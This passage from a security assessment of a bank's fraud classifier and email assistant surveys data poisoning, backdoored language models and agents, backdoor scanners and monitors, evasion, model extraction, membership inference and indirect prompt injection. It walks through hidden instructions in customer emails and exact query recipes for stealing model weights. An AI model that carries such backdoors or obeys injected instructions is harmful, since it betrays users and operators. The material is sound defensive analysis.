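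Two experiments published in autumn 2026 used more harmful behaviour in agents, systems in which a language model carries out actions such as running commands on a computer. In the first, *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to upload the user's login credentials once the system date reached a certain year. They varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data across 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. Again, the count mattered more than the share. But the backdoor was less well hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, because the models often attempted the upload without the trigger.

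On ordinary requests, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model chose the correct action 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a model fine-tuned on only the clean half of the data, so a customer choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the poisoned model.

In the second experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text, so that a trigger would make the model run an attacker's command. They used clean data for every later step. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter model gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

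Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string with only 2,500 poisoned documents, and the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run. The 0.1% dose was 200 times larger, about 500,000 documents, so this behaviour seems to need far more poison than gibberish does to work reliably. They kept the total amount of text fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share made the difference.

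### Compromised datasets and inherited models

These experiments assume that the attacker's material reaches the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an outsider could get it there. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten image datasets that consisted of web addresses with labels or captions. Developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after the dataset was published. By then, some of the domain names have expired and are for sale. A new owner can put a different image at the old address, and developers will download it with the original label or caption. The paper estimated that control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60. For $1,000, an attacker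 could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

File hashes work well against this attack because the image changes after somebody has collected and described it. If the dataset's publisher supplies a hash of each original image, a developer can reject any replacement. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets later included such checks.

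Hashes don't help with the researchers' other example, datasets made from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Moderators usually reverse malicious edits within minutes, but an edit made just before the copy stays in it permanently. A hash computed from that copy will match it, so checking the hash won't reveal the edit. To reduce this risk, they proposed copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to make corrections.

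A more recent study considers comments on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted comments would survive the steps by which developers collect and clean web text. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they replaced real comments with their own in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text. Of these, 5.5% survived the filters for quality and language. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

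0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would have to try posting comments on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Their figure assumes that every website with comments would accept the attacker's, so the real chance of a comment getting into the data is probably lower. Online advertisements were useless for this because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

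The same researchers then trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. The bias was clear after pretraining, but clean fine-tuning removed much of it, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with their backdoor, which worked better in larger models after clean fine-tuning. The difference may arise because clean training data can correct a general preference but contains few examples that would correct the response to a trigger.

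The bank has a smaller version of the same problem with the payment records it buys. It has a contract only with the seller, so it may never learn which merchants the records came from. Some standards and EU rules now require documentation of where training data came from. If the bank had this for each payment, it could remove one merchant's payments and retrain the model.

The bank is even further from the original data with the assistant. The experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that a backdoor from pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning. So even if the bank fine-tunes a downloaded language model on carefully checked emails, it could inherit a backdoor from web pages that its staff have never seen.

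### Malicious code and malicious weights

A downloaded model can be harmful because of code in its file or because of its weights, and these problems need different checks. The Hacker News (2026) distinguishes the two problems in an article about a backdoor scanner from Microsoft.

Some file formats, such as Safetensors, limit a model file to data in a fixed layout. Others can contain instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. The best-known is Pickle, a format for the programming language Python. A malicious Pickle file can run an attacker's commands on the bank's server before the model receives any email.

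*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at 10,023 popular model collections on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models. All were less than about a year old, and 929 (9.3%) still contained Pickle files. The most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Scanners can read the instructions in such a file without running it, but they make mistakes. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. ModelScan missed every malicious file in a group that hid which function it would call. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that analyses what the instructions do in context. It found all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They assembled the test collection themselves, so an independent trial might give worse results. A simpler precaution is to accept only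 formats that store data and no instructions, although this rules out some useful models.

Code scanners and safer file formats don't help against a backdoor in a model's weights. The weights are numbers, so they contain no instructions to scan. If the bank converts the model from Pickle to Safetensors, every weight stays the same, including those that produce the hidden behaviour.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any model a backdoor that nobody can detect by querying the model. For certain training methods, the backdoor stays undetectable even to someone who can examine all the weights and training data. The proof shows what a skilled attacker could do, and actual backdoors may be easier to detect.

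Several research groups have in fact found ways to detect some of them:

- Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the tendency of poisoned language models to memorise the attacker's examples. Their scanner extracts fragments of memorised text, then looks for unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal calculations when a possible trigger is present.
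- *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit of models whose fine-tuning data had been poisoned for one task. Told which task to check, it detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run. When it also had to find the task, it got 53 to 56 right. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.
- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method came up with related phrases, such as "deploy", but none of them set off the backdoor.

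A tester can therefore get useful warnings, but a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest also checking what an agent does, whatever its weights contain. Their monitor examines each action before it runs. It stopped every malicious upload, though these all used the same command, and it also blocked 1.73% of legitimate actions. At the bank, the assistant can only summarise emails and propose labels, which limits the harm a backdoor could do. Staff who accept its proposals without reading the emails would remove much of that protection.

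### The missing questions

Conventional forms lack questions about these threats. Adding yes-or-no questions wouldn't work well, because a supplier that answers "yes" to "Is your model free of backdoors?" is claiming more than anyone can currently demonstrate. The table therefore lists suggested open questions and the information a useful answer would include.

| Threat | Question to add | What a useful answer contains |
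|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | How would you notice that bad training data had made the model slightly worse? | Scores of successive versions on a trusted test set, kept apart from the regular data supply |
| Targeted poisoning | How far could one contributor, or several working together, change the model's decisions? | The largest share of data from any contributor, and the effect of retraining without it |
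| Label manipulation | Who decides the labels, and what independent evidence do you check them against? | The number of labels rechecked, how staff chose them, and the error rate |
| Backdoor | How have you looked for behaviour that appears only under special conditions? | The methods used, the kinds of trigger they can find, and known gaps |
| Compromised third-party dataset | Where did each record come from, and could anyone have changed it between labelling and delivery? | Sources and dates, with hashes computed when the labels were assigned |
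| Compromised pre-trained model | Who trained the model, on what data, and what could it do if it had hidden behaviour? | The training history as far as the supplier knows it, and the limits on the model's actions |
| Malicious code in a model file | Which file formats do you accept, and how do you check a file before loading it? | A list of permitted formats, and a scanner that can read them |

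## Which threats through ordinary use of a model are missed?

An attacker who cannot influence the training data or the model file can still do harm by using the finished model. The bank lets merchants request fraud scores and lets anyone email the disputes department, which is enough access for five kinds of attack. In evasion, a fraudster adjusts a payment until the classifier accepts it. Model extraction gives the attacker a copy of the classifier. Membership inference and model inversion reveal information about the training data. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, such as an email to the bank's assistant.

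### Evasion

The attacker starts with a payment x that the classifier correctly scores as fraud, and looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier as wrong as possible. If L measures the error of the model f when the true label is y, the attacker wants to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

The bound ε keeps the altered payment close to the original, because a fraudster who turns a €900 transfer into a €2 transfer fools the classifier but gains almost nothing. Researchers usually rescale the features first so that the same ε works for both euros and hours.

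Suppose the bank's logistic model has 30 features, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and the bank holds any payment with a fraud probability above 50%. For one fraudulent payment, the sum in the formula is 1.2, giving a probability of 77%. The attacker shifts every feature by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the sum. The sum falls by 30 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.5, to −0.3, and the probability drops to 43%, so the payment goes through. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by only 0.5 × 0.1 × √30 ≈ 0.27, which is far too little to get the payment through.

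A fraudster can learn to evade a bank's fraud model without knowing its weights, by submitting a payment, seeing whether the bank holds it, and adjusting the next one. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes this kind of attack on models that approve or reject credit card applications. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every classifier tested, including XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

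Some of the trial and error can happen outside the bank's system. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that altered transactions designed to fool one card-fraud detector also fooled another with a different structure. A fraudster could therefore train a substitute model, test altered payments on it, and send the bank only those that fooled it.

Success rates like these probably overstate the danger to a bank. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which used records of network traffic, deliberately chosen changes fooled XGBoost 64.7% of the time at the largest size limit tested, compared with 26.1% for random changes of equal size. But the experimenters let every feature vary freely, and they caution that some altered records may not correspond to traffic anyone could send. A fraudster has similar limits, since they can easily choose the amount and time of a payment but can't change the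 age of the payee's account.

Buying a newer model may not reduce the risk of evasion. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested several models on data that included loan applications, and most resisted evasion poorly. The foundation models, which developers pretrain for use on many different tables, were generally more vulnerable than the best conventional models.

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training procedure looks for the most damaging permitted change to each example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed examples:

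minimise over the weights: the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Developers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change them within a set limit (*Adversarial Frontiers*, 2026). This protection often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). A bank that uses it might catch more disguised fraud but also hold more legitimate payments.

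Robustness measurements can also mislead, because a weak test attack makes a model look strong. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when two researchers retested more than 50 defended models with a better set of attacks, they found that most of the original figures had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. A useful question for a supplier would be "How far can someone alter a fraudulent payment before your model misses it, and which attacks did you use to find out?"

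### Extracting a classifier with 31 queries

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that anyone who receives exact probabilities from a logistic model can calculate its weights. Rearranging the bank's formula for 30 features gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀.

The merchant chose the x's and received p, so each query gives one linear equation in 31 unknowns (the 30 weights and the constant b). Thirty-one queries are enough to find them all if the queries are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

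The simplest set of queries begins with one in which every feature is 0. If the classifier returns p = 0.10, then b = ln(0.10 / 0.90) ≈ −2.20. The merchant next sets the first feature to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. If p rises to 0.25, then b + w₁ = ln(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ −1.10, so w₁ ≈ 1.10. Another 29 queries reveal the other weights. The merchant needs the same 31 queries whether the bank trained the model on a thousand payments or a hundred million.

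Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic models trained on a range of public datasets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also copied a model they had trained in their own account on Amazon's commercial service, using 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. The researchers traced the branches of decision trees by varying one feature at a time, because trees don't give the attacker equations to solve.

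A merchant at the bank would face some obstacles. The classifier may use features that the merchant cannot set directly, such as the age of the payee's account, which the bank looks up itself. The interface might also round its scores.

With a good copy of the model, a merchant could score payments without paying the bank, or sell the service to others. Extraction does more serious harm to a fraud detector because it makes evasion easier. A fraudster with a copy can test a million disguised payments on a laptop without any of them appearing in the bank's logs.

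### Copying today's large models

Large language models have billions of weights, so solving for all of them isn't practical. But Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of commercial models. Before choosing a token, such a model calculates a list of h internal numbers. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands of scores. Since all the scores come from only h numbers, the full sets of scores from more than h queries contain redundant information. An attacker can find h by detecting where the redundancy begins, and can then work out the matrix up to a linear transformation.

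Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, with hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The layer is only a small part of each model and is not enough to run it.

Companies that want a large model's abilities can train their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of distilling its Claude models without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, ThePrint had reported that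 Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) repeats the accusation against several of these companies and alleges that GPT, Gemini and Grok models were copied too. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, gives the opposing view. It quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology and points out that distillation is common across the industry.

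Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but objects to who used it, on whose model and through what accounts. Both sides have a commercial or political interest, and the exchange counts are Anthropic's own. Even if exact, the counts cannot measure how much of a competitor's ability came from Claude rather than from the competitor's own research.

A questionnaire could cover both kinds of copying with the question "How many queries would someone need to build a useful copy of your model, and how would you notice them?" For the bank's classifier, the answer to the first part might be 31 queries.

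### Membership inference

An attacker who already has a record, such as the details of one payment, may want to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on. A well-equipped attacker therefore trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the target model's.

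The bank's training data includes disputed payments, so someone who knows that a customer paid a clinic might learn from the answer that the customer probably disputed the bill. The risk depends heavily on the model. One payment among millions hardly changes the 31 numbers in a logistic formula, but a large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can fit individual records closely.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this threat. Researchers prefer to measure the share of training records that an attack correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) when the share of other records it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate) is fixed at a low level. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 payments, of which 100 were in the training data. With a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack finds 10 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 10 others, so about half of the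 payments it flags were in the training data. A second attack finds 50 of the 100, but its false-positive rate of 10% means it also wrongly flags 990 others, so fewer than one in 20 of the payments it flags were in the training data. The first attack does more damage, although it misses 90% of the training records.

For language models, the evidence is fairly reassuring so far. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to run one of the strongest known attacks. They measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that it gives a random training record a higher score than a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary training, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model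 with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model.

The attack was more successful when training repeated the same data. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once on its full dataset, the AUC was 0.620, but it rose to 0.744 with two passes over half the data. Developers often go through fine-tuning data several times, so the results for pretraining may understate the risk to a bank that fine-tunes its assistant on a few thousand customer emails.

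Few attackers could afford hundreds of reference models, and cheaper attacks do worse. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) includes results for several older methods that need no reference models. The most basic one, which uses only how well the model predicts the text, identified 15.3% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 10% for guessing. That false-positive rate is far too high for someone who wants to be sure about a particular customer.

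A bank could ask its suppliers "What share of your training records could an outsider identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%?"

### Model inversion and recovered text

Someone who uses model inversion doesn't need a record to start with. The attacker searches for the input that makes the model most confident about a chosen answer,

x* = the x for which fᵢ(x) is largest,

where fᵢ(x) is the probability that the model gives to answer i. If the model recognises faces and answer i is a person's name, x* can be a recognisable picture of that person.

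An attacker can reduce the number of queries needed for inversion by first extracting a copy of the model. According to Tramèr and colleagues, an earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face, or more than 800,000 for the 40 people in the dataset. They instead used 41,216 queries to extract a close copy of the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from it on their own computer without querying the original again.

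An attacker would learn less from the bank's fraud classifier. Its only outputs are "fraud" and "legitimate", so x* would describe an extreme example of fraud rather than a particular customer. A model that learned to recognise each customer's spending habits would reveal more, because each output would correspond to one customer. Some types of model also store training examples as part of their formula. Tramèr and colleagues extracted one such model, trained on handwritten digits, and recovered images close to the originals.

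With language models, the comparable threat is recovery of training text. A model can memorise passages, particularly those repeated many times in its training data, and reproduce them when a prompt contains their opening words. The backdoor scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues relies on the same tendency. If the bank fine-tuned its assistant on old disputes, someone able to read its answers might obtain names or account numbers from other customers' emails. Only staff see those answers now, but customers would too if the bank let the assistant reply to them.

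A good result on membership inference doesn't rule out extraction of training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attack identified a record as training data and how easily they could extract it from the model. Questionnaires therefore need a separate question for suppliers, such as "Which parts of your training data have you tried to reconstruct from the model's answers, and what did you recover?"

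### Indirect prompt injection

The bank's assistant receives its instructions and the customer's email as a single piece of text. Developers can mark where the email begins, but a language model may still follow instructions in it. A customer could add a sentence telling the assistant to label the payment "fraud", perhaps in white letters on a white background so that staff don't see it.

If a staff member accepts the proposed label, the customer gets an undeserved refund. The false label then enters the fraud classifier's training data, so the email also works as data poisoning. The customer could also use the same sentence to make the assistant write a misleading summary, and staff who read only the summary would be unlikely to notice.

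In 2025, researchers showed that this type of attack worked on a widely used product. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an email could make Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's messages and files, pass internal information to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. The email got past Microsoft's existing filter for malicious instructions. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) gives the flaw's number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711. A conventional question about known vulnerabilities could therefore have alerted a customer to the flaw, but only after somebody had found and reported it.

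Criminals have also started using prompt injection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists its use against deployed AI tools among the methods of opportunistic attackers who search the internet for easy targets.

The questionnaires omit two questions: which text from outsiders the model processes, and what the model could do if it followed instructions in that text. The second matters more, because nobody can list every sentence that might work as an instruction.

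### Why validation and access control don't stop these queries

Input validation works well against older injection attacks, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name. Database commands have a fixed grammar, and programmers can send the name and the command separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Ordinary language has no fixed grammar for commands, so "Please treat this payment as fraud" could be a customer's honest request to the bank or an instruction to the assistant.

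Access control doesn't stop attacks by authorized users, and Tidjon and Khomh note that evasion queries also look normal. The table shows what the bank receives in each attack and what might reveal the attacker.

| Attack | What the bank receives | What might give the attacker away |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A payment with plausible values | A later dispute, or a series of near-identical payments that the bank held |
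| Model extraction | Valid payments that differ from one another | Unusual coverage of the possible values, if the merchant sends enough queries |
| Membership inference | A genuine payment, possibly one that the bank has seen before | Repeated queries about old payments |
| Model inversion | A long series of payments with steadily rising scores | The direction of the series |
| Indirect prompt injection | An email in ordinary language | A proposed label that doesn't match the rest of the email |

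Most of these signs only appear when somebody compares many queries. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. A merchant, however, could extract the bank's classifier without a suspicious series of queries. Any 31 linearly independent payments are enough if the merchant knows their features and receives exact probabilities, and a shop's ordinary sales might provide them in an hour.

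Even a large campaign can consist of genuine requests. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot AI secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. If this is accurate, the customers wrote the queries for their own purposes, so the content would not have looked like an attack.

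Better identity checks would still help against some of the distillation, because the accounts were fraudulent. Anthropic has since tightened verification for the account types the distillers used most. The bank's merchants, however, have signed contracts under their real names. Knowing who they are lets the bank sue an attacker, but only if it notices the attack.

### Limits on queries and answers

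A rate limit caps how many queries a user can send in a given time. It is most useful against attacks that need many queries from a single account. At 1,000 queries a day, a merchant would need about three weeks to send the 20,600 queries that reconstructed one face, which gives the bank some time to notice, but the limit would not slow an attack that needs only 31.

Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic reported nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 860 per account, so a limit of 1,000 a day would hardly have affected the average account. A stricter limit would have caught more accounts, but it would also have stopped many paying customers. A shop that uses the bank, for example, would exceed it on the busiest shopping day of the year.

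Coarser outputs give the attacker less information per query. If the bank rounds its scores to two decimal places, a score of 0.10 could be anything from 0.095 to 0.105, so the attacker knows only that b is between about −2.25 and −2.14. More queries narrow the range. If the bank returns only "hold" or "release", the attacker has to search for the points where the answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. In this example, that means up to 3,100 queries instead of 31, a number that a large merchant might send in a day anyway.

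Coarser outputs are less useful to honest merchants. A shop that receives a score of 0.48 might ask the buyer for identification before sending the goods, but it would not know to do so if it saw only "release". Coarser outputs also do little against evasion, because the attack in *Boundary on the Table* uses only the final decision.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for unusual patterns of use, share information about suspicious accounts, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers make the stolen training data less useful. Altering answers would be risky for the bank, because if it wrongly suspected an honest shop, it would send false fraud scores that the shop relies on and has no way to check.

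### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training record. Developers add random noise during training, chosen so that including or leaving out one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor K. (The technical literature writes K as e^ε, but this ε is unrelated to the bound in evasion.) The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's skill or how many queries they send.

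It translates directly into a limit on membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ K × false-positive rate.

If K is 3, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.3% of the training records. At that rate, the attacker in the earlier example would probably find none of the 100 payments. If K is 3,000, the formula allows a true-positive rate of 100%, so it guarantees no protection at this false-positive rate. A buyer therefore learns very little from the answer "Yes, we use differential privacy" unless the supplier also states the value of K. Many developers use a slightly weaker version of the formula that adds a small constant to the right-hand side.

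The supplier must also say what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single payments and a customer has two payments in the training data, the factor for that customer is K², or 9 instead of 3. With ten payments, it is 3¹⁰, about 59,000. The bank could instead calculate the noise per customer, but would then need to add much more noise.

Adding more noise makes the model less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most on rare kinds of example, which include most fraud. The model may fail to learn a new type of fraud that appears in only a dozen payments, because the method is meant to limit the influence of any few records. This limit can also weaken data poisoning if the attacker controls only a few records.

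Differential privacy protects the training records but not the model. A merchant can still extract all 31 parameters of a noisy logistic model with 31 queries, and fraudsters can still disguise their payments. Differential privacy also doesn't hide general patterns in the training data. If the data shows that customers of a certain clinic often dispute their bills, the model may reveal this about all of them.

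### Restricted permissions

Limiting what a model can do can prevent much of the harm from prompt injection, though not the injection itself. In the attack on Copilot, the assistant could read internal information and had a way to get it to an outsider. The bank's assistant sees one email at a time and cannot send anything, so an instruction to send out account numbers would have no effect.

This protection makes the assistant less useful. If it could look up the customer's earlier payments, it could spot that someone has disputed the same merchant six times, saving staff the search. If it could issue small refunds, customers would get their money sooner. But every added permission also gives more power to whoever wrote the email. The bank could let the assistant look up only the account the email is about, and require staff to approve any payment. The program around the assistant should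 enforce both limits, because the model receives an instruction such as "never issue refunds" as text, just as it receives the email, and a hidden sentence in the email may override it.

The proposed label remains a weak point because it's the one output the assistant must be able to produce. Staff can compare it with the original email, converted to plain text so that hidden words become visible. Doing this for every dispute would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The bank could instead check a random sample and every large claim, and accept that some small false claims will reach the training data.

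## Do the usual risk scores work for these threats?

To decide whether it can tolerate some false claims in its training data, the bank has to compare that risk with the others its security staff face. Analysts usually compare risks by scoring them. In TVRA, they estimate how difficult an attack is and how much of a threat the likely attackers pose, combine the two estimates into a likelihood from 1 to 3, and multiply that by an impact from 1 to 3.

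### From five factors to a risk score

ETSI first calculates the attack potential by adding up points for what an attacker needs to succeed. The points cover five factors from the Common Criteria, a set of standards for evaluating the security of IT products. The table gives the points in the 2025 edition of TVRA but omits some steps of the time factor.

| Factor | What the analyst estimates | Points |
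|---|---|---|
| Time | How long it takes to find the weakness, prepare the attack and carry it out | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | The skill required | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge | How closely guarded the necessary information about the target is | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
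| Opportunity | The access to the target that the attack requires | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none 999 |
| Equipment | The hardware and software required | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The analyst adds the five numbers and looks up the total in a list of five bands. A high total means a difficult attack. Each band is named after the kind of attacker the attack would require, so "basic" is the worst result for the defender.

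Next, the analyst rates the people who might attack. Their motivation ranges from "indifferent" to "focused", and their capability from "very little" to "formidable". A table in the standard converts each pair into a threat level. A committed attacker with significant resources is a severe threat, for example, while an interested one with little capability is a low threat. A second table combines the threat level with the band to give the likelihood:

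| Attack potential required | Negligible threat | Low threat | Moderate threat | Severe threat | Critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (0–9) | Possible | Likely | Very likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Enhanced basic (10–13) | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely | Very likely |
| Moderate (14–19) | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| High (20–24) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
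| Beyond high (over 24) | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

"Unlikely" and "very unlikely" both count as 1, "possible" as 2, and "likely" and "very likely" both as 3.

The impact score is 1 if the possible damage is low, 2 if it is too serious to ignore, and 3 if it threatens something the business depends on. The analyst adds 1 for a moderate number of repeated attacks or 2 for a large number, but the total cannot exceed 3.

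Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a risk score of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 9. Risks scoring 1 or 2 are minor and have "no primary need" for countermeasures. Risks scoring 3 or 4 are major, and risks scoring 6 or 9 are critical and should get the highest priority. ETSI supplies a spreadsheet that calculates the score after the analyst picks each value from a list.

### A stolen database and false disputes

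Suppose professional criminals want to copy the bank's customer database. The analyst estimates that they would need a month (4 points), an expert (6), restricted information about the bank's network (3), moderate access (4) and ordinary computers (0):

4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17.

That is in the moderate band. The criminals are committed and have significant resources, so the threat is severe and the attack is likely, which scores 3. Losing the database would threaten the bank's business, so the impact is also 3. The risk is 3 × 3 = 9, which is critical.

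Suppose a shopkeeper wants to harm a competitor. He recruits customers to buy from the competitor and then report their payments as fraud. If enough of these false reports become labels in the training data, the classifier will start to hold genuine payments to the competitor.

The analyst again allows a month (4), since the shopkeeper has to find accomplices and wait for the bank to retrain. He needs to be proficient (3) and to know that disputes feed the classifier, which the bank doesn't advertise (3). Any customer can dispute a payment (0) with an ordinary phone (0):

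4 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 10.

The total is in the enhanced basic band. The shopkeeper is interested but has little capability, so the threat is low and the attack is possible (2). Wrongly held payments would have a medium impact (2), which makes the risk 2 × 2 = 4, or major.

Both results look reasonable. The calculation correctly handles an attacker who never breaks in, because unlimited access adds no points and so the attack is rated more likely. The difficulty is in choosing the inputs.

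### How far one step moves the result

The table changes one input of the false-dispute example at a time, always to the neighbouring value in the standard.

| Changed input | New result along the way | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time: two weeks instead of a month | 8 points, likely | 6, critical |
| Expertise: layman instead of proficient | 7 points, likely | 6, critical |
| Knowledge: public instead of restricted | 7 points, likely | 6, critical |
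| Knowledge: sensitive instead of restricted | 14 points, unlikely | 2, minor |
| Equipment: specialised instead of standard | 14 points, unlikely | 2, minor |
| Capability: limited instead of little | Moderate threat, likely | 6, critical |
| Capability: very little instead of little | Negligible threat, unlikely | 2, minor |
| Repetition: moderate number of attacks instead of one | Impact of 3 | 6, critical |

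If we also count motivation and impact, the example allows 15 such changes. Six make the risk critical, five make it minor, and four leave it major. Two careful analysts would reach opposite conclusions if one rated knowledge as "sensitive" and the other as "public", the values on either side of "restricted". The first would conclude that the bank has no primary need to act, and the second that it should give this risk the highest priority.

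The database theft also has 15 possible one-step changes, and it stays critical after all of them, partly because its score starts at 9 and can fall somewhat and still be critical. The analyst also has better grounds for the inputs, since security specialists have long experience of break-ins and can test how quickly one succeeds.

For the false disputes, several inputs are hard to set even for an analyst who knows the bank well:

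- **Time and knowledge.** Nobody knows how many false disputes it takes until somebody retrains the classifier with them. The shopkeeper may succeed with a rough guess, or he may need to know which features the classifier uses.
- **Opportunity.** ETSI sets this to "none", worth 999 points, if the target changes before the attacker can finish. Its example is a key that the owner replaces every week when the attack needs two weeks. The bank replaces its classifier every week, so an analyst could apply the rule and get a minor risk. But the false labels stay in the training data and affect each new classifier, so the opportunity continues.
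- **Equipment.** An attacker who prepares training data for a machine-learning tool of his own counts as having bespoke equipment, even if it runs on an ordinary laptop. If the shopkeeper planned his campaign with a substitute model, the total would rise to 17 and the risk would fall to minor. The better-prepared attacker would look less dangerous unless the analyst also raised his capability, which brings the risk back to 4.
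- **Repetition.** Fifty false disputes could be one attack or fifty. A single false dispute does almost no harm to the classifier, so rating each one separately misses the point, but the standard doesn't settle how to count them.

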